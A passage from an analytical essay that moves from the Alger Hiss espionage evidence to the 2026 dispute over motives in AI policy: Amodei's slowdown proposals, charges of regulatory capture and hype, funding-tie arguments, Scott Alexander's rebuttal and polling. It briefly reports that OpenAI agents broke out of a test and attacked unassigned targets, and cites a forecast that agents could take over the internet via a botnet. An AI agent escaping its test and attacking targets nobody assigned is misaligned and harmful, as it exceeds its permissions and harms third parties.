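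| What the cables say about Ales | Hiss | Foote |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for Soviet military intelligence from 1935 | Chambers named him as a spy from the mid-1930s | Edited newspapers in Vermont, with no known link to Soviet intelligence |
| Led a small group that included relatives | Chambers also named his wife and brother | No evidence |
| Passed on military information | Papers he gave Chambers included military matters | No evidence, though he had access to secret papers |
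| Went from Yalta to Moscow | Yes | Yes |
| Was still in Mexico City in early March 1945 | No | Yes, according to Bird and Chervonnaya |

Ehrman, writing in the CIA's journal, suggests that the mismatch over Mexico City arose because the Soviet officer who sent the cable had outdated information about where his agent was. This is a guess, but it requires only one small mistake. The case that Foote was the agent requires him to have spied in Vermont without leaving a trace, and FBI investigations had found no sign that he was disloyal. Hiss's defenders had long objected to condemning a man on doubtful evidence, and Foote, who could not answer the accusation, deserved the same protection.

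In 2009, Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev presented more evidence in *Alger Hiss* and declared the case closed. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, had taken notes on the agency's files in the 1990s that mention Hiss by name. Kisseloff (2009), a defender of Hiss, accepts that some of these passages seem to implicate Hiss when read alone but argues that the accusation fails when they are read in fuller context. The defenders' best remaining point is that other researchers can't check the notes against the files. Bird and Chervonnaya had made a similar complaint in *The Mystery of Ales (Expanded Version)*, published in The American Scholar, about how little of the Russian material on Hiss anyone had seen.

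Together with the documents that Chambers produced in 1948, this evidence makes it very likely that Hiss spied for the Soviet Union and lied about it for almost fifty years. That was bad faith, but it doesn't show what he hoped to achieve. Many Americans who helped Soviet intelligence in the 1930s thought they were helping the main enemy of fascism, and Hiss may have been one of them. He never admitted to spying, so he never gave his reasons.

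## Accusations of hidden motives in the argument over AI policy

Soviet archives eventually helped historians judge the charge against Alger Hiss. No such records exist yet for the argument over AI policy, which turned bitter in the autumn of 2026. But observers can check the accusations against what the people whose motives are in dispute have said publicly about AI over the years, and what their companies have decided since the accusations began.

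### The call to slow down

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging companies to make AI more capable at a slower pace. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and agents belonging to a rival company, OpenAI, had broken out of a test and attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

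According to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

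Amodei expected suspicion. He wrote in the first essay that critics had already accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture because of its warnings and its support for regulation.

### Capture, hype and smokescreens

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan an obvious case of it. He argued that compliance costs are fixed, so a big lab with one family of models can absorb them, but the many businesses that use small custom models can't.

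Whether Sacks is right depends on which models a law would cover, and that can be settled without knowing what Amodei wants. A law about only the most powerful models would not affect small ones. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and modify, so lawmakers might extend the rules to them.

Some of Amodei's critics on the left also fear regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for opposing regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to devise it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they got in the company's way. As evidence that business comes first, Karpf points out that Anthropic had not postponed its plans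 to sell shares to the public.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, since they would work beside much better-paid company staff and eventually apply for jobs at the company. That objection is to the design and would hold whatever Amodei's motives were. Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay called on governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators.

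The journalist Judd Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, suspected that talk of AI safety was hiding other motives. He called Amodei's remedies relatively toothless and pointed out that Chinese companies were offering similar models at a fraction of the cost. He quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were panicking before their share sales and wanted the government to ban competing open-source products in the name of safety. But Legum also reported that Altman had said on 11 September that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, because of everything happening with AI safety, which fits poorly with McNamee's explanation.

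Other critics call the warnings a sales pitch, arguing that they imply a product capable of wiping out humanity must also be capable of office work. If such warnings sold software, we would expect every AI company to issue them, yet Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft downplayed the danger for years. A reputation for caution might still help an individual company, but that is a narrower claim than that fear sells AI in general.

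Critics can fault the AI safety movement without making any claim about its motives. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), for example, blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands, and sincere people could make those decisions.

### Following the money in both directions

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives" in posts that reached a very large audience. Musk said, without offering evidence, that the resignation looked like a setup and part of a "psy op" (psychological operation). Within days, Musk was agreeing with much of Coxon's warning.

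Wang (2026) made a more detailed case in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think AI could cause a catastrophe. Wang argued that effective altruists had planned to win public support for a slowdown and had used OpenAI's incident, Coxon's resignation and an open letter to do so. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the letter in July.

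His evidence is mostly a chain of connections. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that had received $17.9 million from a fund owned by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, donated to a political committee funded largely by Anthropic through another group. Two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident had also received donations connected with Anthropic.

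The connections are probably real, but they are weak evidence of bad faith. People who have feared AI for a decade tend to know one another, work for the same charities and support the same candidates, so these connections are about as likely whether or not anyone is hiding anything. Organising a petition is ordinary politics, and the help from the two non-profits was no secret, since Wang quotes a statement acknowledging it. One of the two bills was an amended version of an existing one, which suggests that its author had the idea before that week.

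Johnston (2026) applied the same method to the other side in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI, then sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups funded by the AI industry.

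Sincere critics would also have posted more that week, because the subject was in the news. Johnston searched for accounts attacking AI safety, so his figures can't show whether its defenders were any less organised. He concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings too, and that some of the heaviest critics had no known ties to the industry. He concludes that the accusation of running a paid campaign fits the accusers as well as it fits their targets.

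Such ties would discredit both camps if they discredited either, and they can be traced indefinitely. Someone could trace the Stanford Review to its co-founder Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, and learn very little about whether Wang means what he writes. Funding is a reason to check what an advocate has left out. An accuser would need evidence that people don't believe what they say to show bad faith, and neither set of connections provides it.

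### Alexander's rebuttal

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about the dangers of AI for many years, responded to the suspicion of the companies in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He called the stories about hype, distraction and capture "clearly false" and gave three reasons: experts outside the big companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be very foolish.

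*Experts outside the companies worry too.* Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, now campaign about the danger. Former employees have also risked money to speak freely, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI even though it could have cost him about $2 million in shares.

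This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the worry. It is weaker evidence about how the companies use it, because a firm can exploit a fear that others sincerely hold. Sacrifices like Kokotajlo's are good evidence that those who left were sincere, but the people who stayed kept their shares. The survey's respondents gave their views on the danger, not on Amodei's plan, and a researcher who fears extinction could think the plan useless.

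A sceptic might add that the survey's lead author, Katja Grace, belongs to the community that raised the alarm about AI. This doesn't change the answers her team got, but it is a reason to check how they chose their sample and how many people answered, since worried researchers may be more likely to reply.

Alexander notes in passing that the third godfather of AI, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. A reader may take this as a hint about LeCun's motives. But LeCun dismissed such fears long before he founded the company, though he was working for Meta at the time. His early statements count in his favour, as Amodei's do.

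*The leaders warned about AI before they had companies.* Alexander's best evidence concerns Amodei, who discussed the risk from superintelligence at length in a recorded conversation in October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they would cooperate. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Grace recalls that by 2009, before any of the prominent AI companies existed, Grace was part of the community that worried about AI.

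Amodei's long-standing fear of AI is unlikely to be a pretext if he held it before it was profitable, but his call for a slowdown is new. He wrote in September that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how they might go wrong. Karpf points out that by 2026 Anthropic was winning the race, and a slowdown that binds everyone tends to protect whoever is ahead. Amodei's stated reason and Anthropic's interest in protecting its lead would both explain why he changed his mind at about the time he did.

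The 2017 interview helps a little to tell them apart, because he already wanted laboratories to cooperate when he had no lead to protect. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race and now helps to lead Guidelight. Hedley's connection to Anthropic's chief executive is more direct than most of those on Wang's list, and it is also evidence that both men held these views nine years before the open letter.

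People who were sincere about the dangers of AI early on may still exaggerate them later. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that it was demonstrably false to call the fear of extinction a corporate stunt, but he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

A plot would be foolish, because companies that call their own products dangerous invite bans and may frighten off investors and customers. So far the warnings have gained them little influence. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that lawmakers and the White House saw the industry's leaders as a growing political liability. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed none of the rules he wanted.

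A company can accept that its product is dangerous and still hope to gain from regulation, and failing to gain is poor evidence that it never tried. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and its smaller rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead. But cigarettes were deadly whatever Philip Morris hoped to gain, so a sceptic who uses this example has to allow that the danger from AI may be real too.

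Alexander's third reason is his weakest, because it assumes that an accuser must believe in a plot, and Karpf does not. His complaint, like Sacks's about fixed costs, would still hold even if every executive were proved sincere. Alexander offers very good evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products, but little evidence against the claim that particular rules would favour them.

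### What the companies did next

In September, critics looked at the AI companies' conduct. Sacks argued that the companies needed nobody's permission to slow down, according to Bolt (2026) in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a model it would delay, and Legum saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back.

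One answer to Sacks doesn't depend on trusting anyone. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, so it can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still decline to stop first. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

VandeHei and Allen report that by the end of November Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. A critic who had counted the lack of any delay against the company should now give it some credit, but not much, because six weeks is short and outsiders can't tell whether the company had other reasons.

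The deeper objection is that people who fear a catastrophe should not be building the technology at all. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes this reaction in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which is roughly what Coxon did. Alexander opposes it. According to Buterin, Alexander wants the more careful companies to build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer before release. Buterin replies that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race. Amodei denies that his own strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

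If the careful-leader strategy is reasonable, a sincere company might well build at full speed, so its speed is weak evidence about its sincerity. But the rule that applied to the critic of the politician's concession applies here too, so a defender who makes this argument can't also cite Anthropic's six weeks as proof of good faith.

### One warning and the speaker's interest

Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His warning is partly testimony and partly argument, and his interest in the outcome matters differently for each.

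The testimony is about how quickly AI is improving inside the companies, which Amodei can see and the public mostly can't. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener starts with a 0.3 probability that the warning is right, and thinks a candid insider would give it with probability 0.8 if it were right and 0.2 if it were wrong. If the speaker were certainly candid, hearing the warning would raise the listener's probability to about 0.63. Now suppose there is an even chance that the speaker only wants favourable rules and would give the warning with probability 0.8 either way. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.6, and the listener's probability should rise only to about 0.41. The suspicion removes about two-thirds of the increase but, as with the official's claim about the factory, it is no reason by itself to go below 0.3.

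The argument starts from an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Both companies disclosed it, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it. Anyone can read what the agents did and ask whether more capable agents with the same faults would do much more damage. They can also ask whether defences would improve as quickly as the agents, which is a reasonable objection to the forecast. Amodei's shares in Anthropic don't affect the answer to either question.

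Sacks's arguments should also be judged apart from his possible motives. He has made his career in venture capital and advises a president who has called the fear of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", but neither fact changes how much it costs a small firm to comply with an audit.

Amodei can also be sincere about caution and gain from it. He says that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so caution helps it recruit. Sincerity doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In Kunda's account, someone who wants his company to do well could honestly find the arguments for rules it already follows more persuasive than the arguments for rules it doesn't. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already carries out. This fits both a selfish motive and a selfless one, because someone who thought the tests valuable would also adopt them and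 then recommend them.

Karpf wrote that readers who regard Amodei as the good man of AI will find the essay responsible, while those who regard him as a huckster will find it more of the same. On this account, the essay is an ambiguous act like the postponed inquiry, and it leaves allies and critics about as far apart as before.

### How partisan the subject has become

Party loyalty explains less of this dispute than it does of most. Sacks and Wang attack the slowdown from the right, while Noah suspects the companies from the left. Critics in both parties have noticed the same possible benefit, which fits suspicion that someone stands to gain better than it fits party loyalty.

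Public opinion of AI companies is becoming more partisan, though not equally for each company. In a yearly survey of corporate reputations by Axios and the Harris Poll, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was 1 point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 companies overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th. Axios links the wider gaps partly to the change of president and partly to young people, who lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs.

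The table adds figures from surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 2025 and from a June 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) on 1,007 likely voters. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported the Pew figures in November 2025, and *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) summarised the AIPI report.

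| Percentage who agreed | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 51 | 50 |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 36 | 54 |
| Trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 54 | 33 |
| The industry needs regulatory guardrails (AIPI) | 82 | 77 |
| Companies must test for safety before release (AIPI) | 72 | 72 |
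| Nobody should build it until it is controllable (AIPI) | 84 | 83 |

The parties' equal concern in Pew's survey is new. Among Democrats it rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while among Republicans it fell by 9 points after 2023. AIPI favours regulation, and few people will tell a pollster they oppose an off switch or a safety test, so its figures may overstate support for any actual bill. Both parties answered the same questions, so their agreement is harder to attribute to the wording.

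Republicans and Democrats therefore differ little over whether AI needs rules, but a good deal over whom they trust to enforce them. In 2025 Republicans trusted a government led by their own party, and Democrats had more faith in Europe's. Like the polls about strikes on Syria, these surveys measured trust and don't show what people think officials or executives want. The Pew and AIPI surveys came before the September dispute, so opinion may have changed since.

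### No direct measurements

No study appears to have measured the motives that people arguing about AI policy attribute to one another. Johnston counted accusations but did not measure how many people believe them or whether people would make them against an ally. The psychological findings in the earlier sections therefore apply to this dispute only by analogy.

The analogy is plausible in some respects. The studies by Reeder and by Little and Nunnari linked bias to high involvement in an issue and to arguing a side. Most people quarrelling over AI are involved in the issue, and many argue for a living. Even people who object to unfair suspicion can be harsh about opponents. Nine days before he published his rebuttal, Alexander told the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous, that his public writing about it was "dishonorable". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker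 On AI* (2026), though, he also set out to answer Pinker's arguments.

The analogy is weak in other respects. The camps are small and cut across the parties, and many of their members have known one another for years and have long records of what each has said. Money is also at stake, often in public view, so suspicion may be better founded here than between strangers who vote differently.

Researchers could use a label-swap experiment to test whether people judge an AI policy proposal by who wrote it. Participants from each camp would read the same proposal for embedded evaluators, randomly attributed to the head of a leading AI company, a university scientist or an investor in small AI firms. They would rate the author's motives and the strength of the proposal separately. Ratings of motive could reasonably differ, because the three stand to gain different things, but differences in how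 well people thought the evaluators would work would be much harder to defend, since everyone read the same details. An ideological Turing test given beforehand could also show whether those who suspected bad faith were the ones who could not state the other side's case.
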